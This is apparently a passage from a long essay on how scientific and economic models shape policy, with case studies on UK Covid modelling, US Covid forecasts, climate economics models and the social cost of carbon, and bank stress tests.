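Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance thought that they wanted to show they were listening to evidence, but that the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". It implied that there was one scientific view and that this view alone determined policy. Epidemic models could not have determined policy alone, because they left out most of what ministers had to weigh. Ferguson told the Inquiry that his model did not account for voluntary changes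 in behaviour or the indirect consequences of restrictions, according to a commentary critical of the Inquiry (UnHerd, 2023).

Whitty pointed out that economic, social and operational considerations also rightly influenced decisions. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had recognised the limits of the phrase by 28 February 2020, because many of the choices were moral and political, but the government continued to use it. McLean thought the press conferences added to the confusion, because scientists stood next to ministers but nobody represented the other kinds of evidence.

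Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that the phrase made scientists responsible for decisions, since politicians considered the advice and then decided. But Hallett concluded that by using the phrase governments "downplayed their responsibility for their own decision-making". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, called the phrase a "shield" for unpopular decisions. When the 4,000-a-day curve did not come true, public criticism fell on the modellers, although ministers had decided to use the curve.

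### How an estimate of 23,000 deaths became a headline

The summary of the Inquiry's own report gave a model result without its conditions. It stated that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock and colleagues, 2021), on which Ferguson also worked, produced this figure. It fitted an epidemic model that included care homes to data from each English region, estimated how transmission had changed over time, and then reran the model with the measures a week earlier. First-wave deaths fell from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. Subtracting the ends of that interval from 48,600 gives between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths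 avoided.

The wording varied with the length of the document. The main report said it was "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths. In a spoken statement, published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that "the evidence suggests" this. The executive summary said that modelling had "established" it. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* said that, according to the report, the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths". None of the three shorter versions gave the interval around the estimate.

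Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry about the summary in February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), he objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the figure, but he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. He also corrected the summary's explanation of the figure, which mentioned only the mandatory lockdown. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March a week earlier.

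Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine, attended a meeting in September 2020 at which Boris Johnson heard from scientists who dissented from the official advice. On the day the Covid Inquiry published its Module 2 report, Heneghan and Tom Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, called it thorough but said it often took premises at face value. In February 2026 they argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Their *When the Curve Turned* maintains that COVID-19 rates were already falling before the lockdown came into force.

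The timing of deaths provides some of the evidence that infections began to fall before the lockdown on 23 March 2020. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, whereas a graph that Johnson saw on 24 March put the peak around 15 to 20 April. People who died of COVID-19 typically did so about three weeks after infection, which suggests that infections peaked by about 20 March. This date is uncertain because the delay varies a great deal between patients. In Knock and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the national lockdown brought R consistently below 1.

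The dispute makes Humpherson's correction important. If infections were already falling on 23 March, voluntary measures and people's own caution had been enough to bring them down. If both had come a week earlier, they would still have saved lives, but the benefit would not have come mainly from making the lockdown mandatory sooner. The model's timing for the fall in transmission would also be wrong, which would put the figure of 23,000 in doubt.

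The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied that "established" had been too definitive and that the summary should have expressed more uncertainty. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he nonetheless stands by the finding, because Hallett based it on all the evidence and used the model only as an illustration. He adds that the published paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved as well, and that learning this "does not change the position". This is a reasonable defence of the view that the government should have acted earlier, but a weaker defence of the claim that the mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier, since the model did not test that change on its own. The Inquiry has since introduced stricter checks on statistics in its summaries.

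### A model that anyone could read

In the United States, the most prominent model in spring 2020 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. For each state, its website gave a projected peak date, the number of hospital beds needed that day, and total deaths. The first version, in late March, projected about 81,000 US deaths over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,000 to 162,000. The White House showed IHME's curves at its briefings. In early April, IHME lowered its central estimate to about 60,000, and President Trump began to mention totals of that size. US deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and 100,000 in late May.

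The original IHME model's results were easy to read, but they rested on an assumption that few readers would have noticed, that daily deaths would fall after the peak as fast as they had risen. The model fitted a curve of this fixed shape to the deaths so far. It did not represent people infecting one another, so it could not project what would happen if people started to mix again. The researchers initially set the timing of the peak largely from the experience of Wuhan, where the lockdown was much stricter. In most American states, deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. In early May, IHME added a model of transmission and raised its projection to about 134,000 deaths by August.

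*Learning as we go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's forecasts of daily deaths in each state. Outcomes should fall outside an accurate 95% interval 5% of the time. With the first version of the model, the next day's deaths fell outside the interval in as many as 70% of states. Fewer did with later versions, but mainly because the intervals were wider. The central estimates were no more accurate. A governor could read IHME's result at a glance, but would have been misled about how much to rely on it.

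Nicholas Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of research teams each week in a standard format and combined them into an ensemble. *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S.* (Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,512 of the ensemble's forecasts of total deaths with what happened between May and July 2020. At every horizon from one to four weeks, between 92% and 96% of outcomes fell within the 95% intervals.

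The two evaluations are not directly comparable. The IHME test covers the first weeks, when deaths were rising fast and states reported them irregularly, while the Hub's covers a calmer period and counts cumulative deaths, which are easier to forecast than daily ones. But the ensemble also did well over a longer period. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that it was the most consistently accurate source of forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021. Only about two-thirds of the 27 individual models assessed were more accurate than a simple baseline that projected recent deaths forward. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead.

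Decision-makers could read the ensemble as easily as IHME's model, because it also produced one central line with a band around it. Nobody could trace how dozens of models produced their results at once, but officials could judge from the ensemble's published record how far to rely on it. SPI-M-O's own ensemble usually projected less than four weeks ahead. This limit made the results more reliable but excluded the date of the peak and the final death toll, which politicians most wanted to know. A governor who wanted to know what would happen if the state reopened its bars needed a scenario rather than a short-term forecast, and would have to keep the scenario's conditions in mind.

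## Use: climate economics models that are cited more than obeyed

The first premise of the case for simplifying is that a risk model does good only by changing decisions. Climate economics models are a good test of this premise because governments have funded and cited them for more than 30 years but have seldom followed their recommendations. Researchers who study evidence in government distinguish three ways officials use a model. In instrumental use, officials base a decision on the model's result, for example when they approve a regulation because its calculated benefits exceed its costs. In conceptual use, the model shapes how they see a problem, including which options they think they have. In symbolic use, they cite the model to support a choice they have already made, and this has an effect only if it helps the choice survive, say in court or in parliament.

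Climate economics models have probably influenced policy most through their concepts, and much of that influence came from models too complicated for any negotiator to follow. This is a problem for the idea that simplicity brings influence.

### Two families of model

*Expanding the possible* divides integrated assessment models into two families. Cost-benefit models such as DICE weigh climate damage against the cost of cutting emissions. The larger process-based models, which represent power plants, vehicles and farmland in detail, mostly calculate the cheapest way to meet a given limit on warming.

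The two families differ greatly in size. Wei Peng, a modeller then at Pennsylvania State University, said in a 2021 interview with Resources for the Future, a research institute, that DICE, the best-known cost-benefit model, runs in a spreadsheet. A process-based model needs a programming language, a lot of computing power and minutes to hours for each solution. If officials ignored models mainly because they were hard to follow, DICE should have influenced climate targets more than the larger process-based models did.

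### How DICE finds an optimal temperature

In DICE, Nordhaus represents the harm from warming with a very short equation. In simplified form:

share of output lost = a × warming²

In the 2016 version, a is 0.00236 and warming is in °C above the pre-industrial level. At 3 °C, the world loses 0.00236 × 9, or 2.1% of its output. At 6 °C, it loses 8.5%, because doubling the warming quadruples the loss. Nordhaus based the equation on published damage estimates and added 25% for harms those studies left out.

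A tonne of CO2 does damage for centuries, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate r, the annual rate at which an analyst reduces the value of future costs and benefits. Damage D that occurs t years from now has a present value of D/(1 + r)^t.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 |
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 5.5% | $5 |
| 7% | $1 |

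Economists often calculate the discount rate as r = ρ + η × g. Here ρ is how much less people count merely because they live later, η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, while Nordhaus's 2007 version of DICE used about 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. A dollar of damage a century away therefore counted about 50 times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. Climate data could not settle this disagreement, because Stern chose ρ on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people earn on investments.

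The two economists also told different stories. Stern warned that inaction would cost at least 5% of world output every year, while acting now would cost about 1%. Nordhaus recommended a "ramp", a modest carbon tax that rises over time. Beck (2017), in *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*, argues that models influence policy through such stories as well as through numbers. Beck analyses four variations of DICE as four different stories. A minister who hears only the story could easily mistake a judgement about how much weight to give future generations for a finding about the climate.

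### Where the temperature targets came from

DICE's optimal path has never matched the limits that governments adopted. In the 2007 version, warming on that path reached 2.6 °C in 2100 and kept rising afterwards. Warming in 2100 was about 3.5 °C in the 2016 version and about 2.7 °C in the 2023 version. Governments agreed to limit warming to 2 °C and then, in the 2015 Paris Agreement, to well below 2 °C while pursuing 1.5 °C.

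Nordhaus was one of the first people to mention 2 °C. In the 1970s, long before DICE, he noted that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. This comparison involved no calculation of costs and benefits. Around 1990, an international advisory group proposed 2 °C as a limit beyond which the risk of serious damage would grow rapidly. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, trace the limit's entry into the UN talks to scenario analysis from 1991 and date its adoption by all parties to 2009. An expert dialogue that began in 2012 then helped lead to the inclusion of both 2 °C and 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement. Small island states had campaigned for 1.5 °C because rising seas threatened their territory.

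The targets therefore came from scientific judgement and negotiation, and DICE's optimum had little visible effect on them. *Policy-relevance of emission scenarios*, a preprint of the survey by Pedersen and colleagues, presents 2 °C as a successful simplification. Scientists gave negotiators a threshold that non-specialists could understand and turn into a goal, while continuing to state how uncertain it was.

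Governments may have done better by ignoring DICE than by following it. In 2020, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the climate equations and damage estimates in the 2016 version, then ran it using a large group of experts' views on how much weight to give future generations. The optimal path kept warming within 2 °C under about three-quarters of those views, and within 1.5 °C under about a third. If governments had followed the 2016 result, they would have aimed for about 3.5 °C of warming because of assumptions that researchers revised within a few years.

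Governments have followed a detailed environmental model at least once. In the early 1990s, European negotiators used RAINS, a model of acid rain, to work out how much each country should cut its sulphur emissions. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 conference session at which Clair Gough of the University of Manchester used this case to argue that such models can be politically decisive, although they contain value judgements and cannot replace negotiation. The negotiators had first agreed on a goal for reducing acid deposition, and RAINS calculated a low-cost way to reach it. DICE is used for a politically harder task, calculating the goal itself.

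### The critics and the modellers

The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in 2013 that integrated assessment models were "close to useless" for policy analysis and that their numbers created an illusion of knowledge. He objected that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, that the damage equation has no basis in theory or data, and that policymakers can learn nothing from the models about catastrophic warming, which matters most.

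Stern complained the same year that the models grossly underestimate the risk. The damage equation shows why. If the economy grows by 2% a year, output is 7.2 times as large after a century. The 8.5% loss from 6 °C of warming would still leave it 6.6 times as large. DICE thus implies that people on a planet 6 °C warmer would be far richer than people today, although such warming could make large regions uninhabitable. Stern argued that warming could also slow growth itself, by destroying capital and disrupting societies. In 2015, he and Simon Dietz added this effect to DICE, along with damage that rises more steeply and a wider range of possible warming. Deep cuts in emissions were optimal in the modified model.

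This result supports Stern's view that the standard assumptions were wrong, but it also shows that a critic could demonstrate the error with a small, open model. John Weyant of Stanford University defended the models on similar grounds in 2017, replying to critics that they are better suited to giving insights, such as which assumptions matter, than precise numbers. Beck interviewed modellers and observed them at work. The modellers acknowledged that some of their choices involved values, and Beck found that careers, resources and habit also influenced the models. But Beck argues that no model is free of values, and concludes that these are "useful, albeit imperfect" if modellers state their assumptions openly.

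Pindyck proposed replacing the models with a survey of experts. He asked them how likely climate change was to cause very large economic losses, and how much the world would have to cut emissions to prevent those losses. Dividing the value of the losses by the size of the cut gave an average cost of $200 or more per tonne of CO2, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts. This method is far easier to follow than an integrated assessment model, but the experts still had to rely on their own assumptions about the climate and economy, which nobody else can inspect.

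### The social cost of carbon

Cost-benefit models have come closest to deciding policy in the United States, through the social cost of carbon. This is the value in today's money of all the damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. A regulator multiplies it by the tonnes of emissions a rule would prevent and adds the result to the rule's benefits. Officials can use this single number without knowing anything about the models behind it.

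A court helped bring the social cost of carbon into regulation. Officials setting fuel-economy standards had given CO2 reductions no value because published estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in a ruling that became final in 2008, saying the value was "certainly not zero". The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) then set the first government-wide values by averaging the results of DICE and two similar models, FUND and PAGE. Official values have changed repeatedly since.

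| Year | Value per tonne of CO2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Global damage, 3% discount rate |
| 2013 | About $32 | Same method, newer versions of the three models |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | Damage within the US only, discount rates of 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | Global damage, 3% discount rate, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | Global damage, 2% discount rate, new models |
| 2025 | None | Uniform estimate withdrawn |

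The rows are only roughly comparable, because the 2010 and 2013 values are for a tonne emitted in 2010 and the 2021 and 2023 values are for a tonne emitted in 2020. But inflation and timing explain little of the range from $1 to $190. In 2010, raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 5% was enough to lower the result from $35 to $5. Counting only domestic damage lowered it further. Supporters of a domestic value argue that American rules should serve Americans, while supporters of a global value reply that damage abroad also affects Americans and that other countries may cut emissions in return.

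The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2010) criticized the $21 value as far too low. It equalled about 20 cents on a gallon of petrol, too little to change much. SEI also found fault with all three models, including FUND's assumption that warming would greatly reduce deaths, which readers could not have known from the single number.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the three old models. A peer reviewer called the new estimates a "huge advance" (EPA 2023). The calculation starts with probabilities for future population, income and emissions, converts the emissions into climate change, estimates the damage and then discounts it. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) allow a rough comparison of the effects of new science and of discounting. At a discount rate of 2.5%,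 the value of a tonne emitted in 2030 rose 57%, from $89 in the 2021 estimates to $140 in the 2023 ones. Within the 2023 estimates, lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplied the value by 2.7, to $380.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the official estimates of the social cost of carbon. Nine days later, the Department of Transportation barred itself from using them, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). In May, a White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), ended the policy of using a uniform value and stated that agencies would need to put a price on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. It cited uncertainty, including about economic growth, technology, discount rates and even whether emissions are changing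 the climate. It warned that highly uncertain dollar figures could mislead people when officials set them beside more concrete costs.

That warning has some force, because officials in the experiments paid more attention to the size of an effect than to the quality of the evidence. But uncertainty about a cost is a reason to report a range. Omitting the cost has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, which the appeals court had rejected. Pindyck also thought the models' precision was illusory, yet his alternative produced a higher value than the government's.

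In February 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA expected the repeal to add 8,300 million tonnes of emissions by 2055. EPA calculated the repeal's effects in four scenarios, none of which put a value on climate damage. The repeal gained $920 billion overall in the most favourable scenario and lost $180 billion in the least favourable. At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions would do about $1.6 trillion of damage, giving the repeal a net cost in every scenario. At $8 a tonne, the damage would be $66 billion. These damage estimates are rough, because an official calculation would value and discount each year's emissions separately.

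Still, a higher social cost of carbon might not have saved the standards, because EPA mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate. The figure may also have mattered less than expected while it was in force. Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal regulations issued from 2008 and reported in 2015 that including the social cost of carbon generally did not change which option came out best. The 2024 standards for cars and vans fit this pattern. EPA estimated that they would have a net benefit of about $2 trillion and avoid 7.2 billion tonnes of emissions, worth about $1.4 trillion at $190 a tonne. By this rough arithmetic, the benefits would have exceeded the costs even with carbon valued at zero.

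The social cost of carbon thus appeared in thousands of pages of regulatory analysis but may have been decisive for few rules. Its simplicity made it easy to apply, but also easy to change or remove. An administration could get a different number, without Congress, by changing the discount rate or counting only domestic damage. The Congressional Research Service reports that the lower values used in Trump's first term played a role in repealing or revising earlier rules. In September 2026, EPA also moved to scrap limits on power plants' climate pollution (CBS News, *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*, 2026).

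### Complex models in the IPCC's reports

Process-based models have also influenced governments through the IPCC's reports. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, examined all 33,585 references in the IPCC's six reports on cutting emissions. On average, 10.2% were to work by researchers who use integrated assessment models, although research with these models makes up only 0.5–1% of climate research. The chapters that relied most on such work formed 14.4% of the reports but received 28.8% of the citations in the summaries for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

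*Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments*, a summary on the website of the researchers' university, FAU, states that the reports cite the models at least 10 times more than their share of the climate policy literature would suggest, and that the reports' summaries cite them 20 times more. The paper supports a factor of 10 only in comparison with all climate research, much of which has nothing to do with cutting emissions. Compared with research on cutting emissions, the factor is between three and eight. The measure is also imprecise, because Gusheva and colleagues counted everything written by 185 researchers as modelling research and judged the summaries by the chapters they cite. The models' share fell in the latest report, published in 2022.

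Even the smaller factor is large for models that few delegates could follow. Gusheva and colleagues offer several explanations: no other field combines so much research in a form useful for policy, many of the modellers were also IPCC authors, and governments may find the results easy to accept because global pathways commit no particular country to anything.

These models have plausibly affected which solutions governments consider, though a citation in an IPCC report does not itself count as use. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that the models encouraged policymakers to treat carbon prices as essential, because a carbon price is the only policy they explicitly include. Peng notes that a modeller can impose a carbon tax with "just a line of code", while politicians often prefer regulations, whose costs voters notice less. Governments also adopted net-zero dates that came from the models'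 pathways. This conceptual use can do harm as well as good, depending on what the models leave out.

Pedersen and colleagues surveyed the 278 officials who act as their countries' contact points for the UN climate talks, and 57 answered at least part of the survey. Most considered scenarios useful for negotiating treaties, but 27% were unsure what emission scenarios show or did not know them at all. While 77% wanted simpler communication, nearly half asked for more detail, most often about their own countries. One European official had based national plans on scenarios published in 2000 because the data for the newer ones were "too complex".

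These requests are compatible, because the officials wanted a clearer presentation of a model that contained more of what they needed, such as the costs of particular policies in their own countries. Removing detail from the model would satisfy the first request but make the second harder to meet. The sample is small and probably favours officials with an interest in scenarios, so the share who are unfamiliar with them may be higher. Robertson (2025), in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, argues that the models remain a "black-box" in IPCC reports despite efforts to make them more transparent.

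### The carbon budget

One result from complex climate models survives simplification almost intact. Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of CO2 that people have ever emitted:

extra warming ≈ 0.45 °C × (further emissions in billions of tonnes / 1,000)

Another 400 billion tonnes would therefore add about 0.18 °C. Reversing the calculation gives a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. In 2021, the IPCC estimated that emitting 400 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 would leave a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The world has since emitted most of that, at about 40 billion tonnes a year.

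Several research groups, including one led by Myles Allen, who later criticised the "12 years" slogan, established this relationship in 2009. It holds because two effects roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of them. The date and place of an emission hardly matter, so a budget can ignore both with little loss of accuracy. An official can check the sum by hand, and its clear implication for policy is that CO2 will keep warming the planet until net emissions reach zero.

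The budget leaves some things out. The IPCC's likely range for the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27–0.63 °C, so 400 billion tonnes would add between 0.11 and 0.25 °C. Methane and other gases need a separate allowance, and the formula doesn't determine how countries should divide the budget. But these limits are easy to state beside the number. Researchers needed detailed models to discover that the details cancel out, so the budget supports building complex models first and simplifying their results afterwards.

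### Carbon removal in simplified pathways

A carbon budget covers net emissions, so a pathway can exceed it for decades and then remove the excess CO2 from the air. Pathways in the IPCC's 2014 report relied heavily on this. In 101 of the 116 scenarios likely to keep warming below 2 °C, the world removed more CO2 than it emitted at some point after 2050. In many of them, it did so by burning plants for energy and burying the CO2, a technology that hardly existed at the time.

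The discount rate helps to explain why. Suppose removing a tonne of CO2 in 60 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, that cost has a present value of about $11, so a cost-minimising model will select future removal over any emission cut today that costs more than $11 a tonne. In 2019, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested the effect with a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. When they lowered the rate from 5% to 2%, the cheapest pathway's overshoot of the budget fell from 46% to 16%, and the initial carbon price rose from $21 to $55.

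In models that let the world exceed the carbon budget and return to it by 2100, net zero comes 5 to 15 years later and peak warming is 0.08–0.16 °C higher. The temperature in 2100 does not show these differences. At the 2025 conference session, Gaurav Gharde of the University of Manchester criticised such models for using carbon removal to defer action, which could also worsen conflicts over land in poorer countries.

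The IPCC disclosed this assumption in the summary of its 2018 report, which stated that all pathways to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot use between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon removal this century. But the public message, to cut emissions by about half by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050, omits it. By the carbon budget formula, failing to remove those tonnes would add between 0.05 and 0.45 °C of warming. Anyone who states a net-zero date could show how much it depends on removal by also stating the number of tonnes to be removed.

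Most pathways also assumed that governments could carry out whatever was cheapest. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* ran eight process-based models with and without limits on what governments can realistically achieve. Adding these limits cut the most ambitious pathways' chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C from about even to between 5% and 45%. Local opposition can also disrupt a cheap plan. In Vienna, Chapman and colleagues report, planners revised model-based plans for replacing fossil-fuel heating in homes after surveys showed that the public opposed them.

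## Credibility: what bank stress tests show about open and secret models

Climate economics models have seldom decided a policy. In the United States, by contrast, a rule uses each large bank's stress test result to set how much capital the bank must hold. Banks therefore have good reason to study the model, dispute it and adapt to it, and supervisors must decide how much of it to reveal. Publishing a model lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it also shows banks which risks the model misses. The most open stress test in American history failed badly. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, kept the details of its own models secret for years and is now making them public.

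### How a test result becomes a capital requirement

Suppose a bank starts a test with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it loses $5 billion and earns $1 billion in the scenario's recession, and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its capital ratio falls from 12% to 8%.

The US rule uses the size of this fall, not the final 8%. A large bank needs a minimum ratio of 4.5% plus a stress capital buffer, which covers the fall and a year of planned dividends so that the bank would still meet the minimum after the recession. If this bank plans to pay $1 billion in dividends, its buffer is 5% and its total requirement is 9.5%. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%, and the largest banks face a further surcharge, according to Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1*. A bank that drops below its requirement has to limit dividends,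 share buybacks and bonuses.

The bank in the example has 2.5 percentage points to spare. If the Fed revised its loan model so that the loss in the scenario fell from $5 billion to $4 billion, the requirement would fall to 8.5%. The bank could then pay its shareholders another $1 billion, although its assets would be no safer.

### Why investors believed the American test of 2009

The first US test took place in early 2009, when investors doubted that banks had admitted all their losses and feared that the government would nationalise some banks. The Fed and other regulators tested the 19 largest banks and published each bank's result, which was unusual. Ten banks needed more capital. According to newspaper headlines collected by the blog beSpacific, they needed $75 billion in total, and losses in the scenario were up to $599 billion.

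The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), an audit for Congress, found that nine of the ten raised it privately. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, received money from a different Treasury programme. The Treasury closed the programme set up for the test without making any investments through it.

The scenario proved harsher than reality for most types of loan, although some critics had called it too mild. It assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the 1930s. For first mortgages, the scenario's losses averaged 3.5% to 4.25% a year, whereas the banks lost 1.9% in 2009. On credit cards, they lost 10.1%, slightly more than the scenario's 9% to 10%.

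European supervisors found far smaller shortfalls when they ran similar tests in July 2010 and July 2011. Ireland's central bank ran a separate test in between.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall | Public money available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | Yes, from the Treasury |
| Europe, 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Only from each bank's own government |
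| Ireland, March 2011 | 4 | 4 | €24 billion | Yes, from international rescue loans |
| Europe, 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | Only from each bank's own government |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the 2010 European test. Four months later, Ireland agreed a rescue package of €85 billion, with up to €35 billion for its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the 2011 test with a ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the required 5%. That October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian business for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing. Spain's Bankia passed the same test with 5.4% and asked for €19 billion ten months later.

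The European scenarios left out the danger that worried investors most, a government default. The 2010 test counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, and banks planned to hold most of theirs to maturity. The 2011 test required some provisions for the rest but still assumed that no government would default. In March 2012, Greece's private lenders gave up more than half the face value of their bonds. Dexia also depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and the test measured capital, not whether a bank could keep borrowing.

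### Disclosure, severity and backing

The American test differed from the European ones in its disclosure, its severity and its backing from public money, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to its credibility. In the 2011 European test, supervisors published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's bonds. This let analysts calculate for themselves what a default would cost, but confidence in European banks fell further that autumn. Disclosure was therefore not enough to make a mild test credible.

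A stress test's severity is hard to separate from its financial backing, because a supervisor with no money to offer has a reason to avoid finding a large shortfall. GAO reports a concern that publishing bad results without such backing could cause runs on the weaker banks. In Ireland, the rescue loans had already supplied the money when the central bank hired the investment firm BlackRock to estimate loan losses in detail. In 2011, the two banks that had passed the previous year's test were found to need €18.5 billion between them. Deposits at Irish banks stabilised later that year, though cheaper European loans to the government also helped.

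Market reactions in 2009 show that investors learned something from the stress test results themselves. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain. Investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. The larger a bank's capital shortfall was relative to what investors expected, the worse its returns were.

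To estimate that expected shortfall, the researchers used an earlier announcement in which the government said it would not nationalise banks over their stress test results and set out the terms on which it would provide capital. As Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's blog, explains, the announcement mattered only to banks that investors expected to fall short, so each bank's share price reaction indicated the size of the expected shortfall. The results then moved prices further, which means they contained information beyond the promise of public money.

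Because this method compares banks with one another, it would not detect a calming effect if the promise of money reassured investors about all banks equally. The blog concludes that information from the test ended the panic, but only on the premise that a lack of information had caused it.

Later research is less consistent. Heitz and Wheeler describe mixed findings on whether American and European stress test results gave investors new information. Ahnert, in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, cites three studies in which US results significantly affected the prices of bank shares or of insurance against bank default, and a fourth that found no significant effect. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors use US results to predict dividends and to judge how resilient banks are. A rise in a bank's share price after a good result may therefore mean only that investors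 expect larger dividends.

### A published model that went stale

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee American mortgages, about $5.2 trillion worth by mid-2008. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and required it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. The law also required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box", and the agency published every equation and parameter.

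The test took effect in 2002. OFHEO (2002) called it "state-of-the-art" when both companies passed for the first time. In a paper that Fannie Mae commissioned, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag estimated that the chance of the test's scenario occurring was at most one in 500,000. They concluded that the risk of default was "effectively zero" if the companies held enough capital to pass. Both companies reported more than enough capital to pass in all 24 quarters in which the rule applied. In September 2008 the government took them over, and their rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

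In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. This part estimated a loan's chance of default from features such as its age, its size relative to the house's value, and the chance that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO had estimated the parameters from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. In those data, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16.

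Even when Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but the actual rates were about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. They then calculated what the stress test would have shown with a better model under OFHEO's scenario.

| Version of the model | When the capital needed first exceeded the legal minimum of 0.45% of loans | Capital needed when the government took over |
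|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| With new estimates every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| With new estimates, credit scores, loan documentation and unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

Extra detail made this model more accurate, whereas the five-indicator model of bank failure did worse than simpler ones on small samples. The mortgage data covered millions of loans, enough to estimate the effect of each new variable, while bank failures are rare. But Frame and colleagues chose those variables after the crisis, so the last row probably overstates what a careful regulator would have achieved at the time. Re-estimating the existing model required no such hindsight and would have given a warning three quarters earlier.

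The scenario was also too mild. In the test, house prices rose for ten quarters, the period when new loans are most likely to default, and then fell by 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in reality. With the actual fall in prices, the most detailed model would have shown too little capital almost two years before the takeover.

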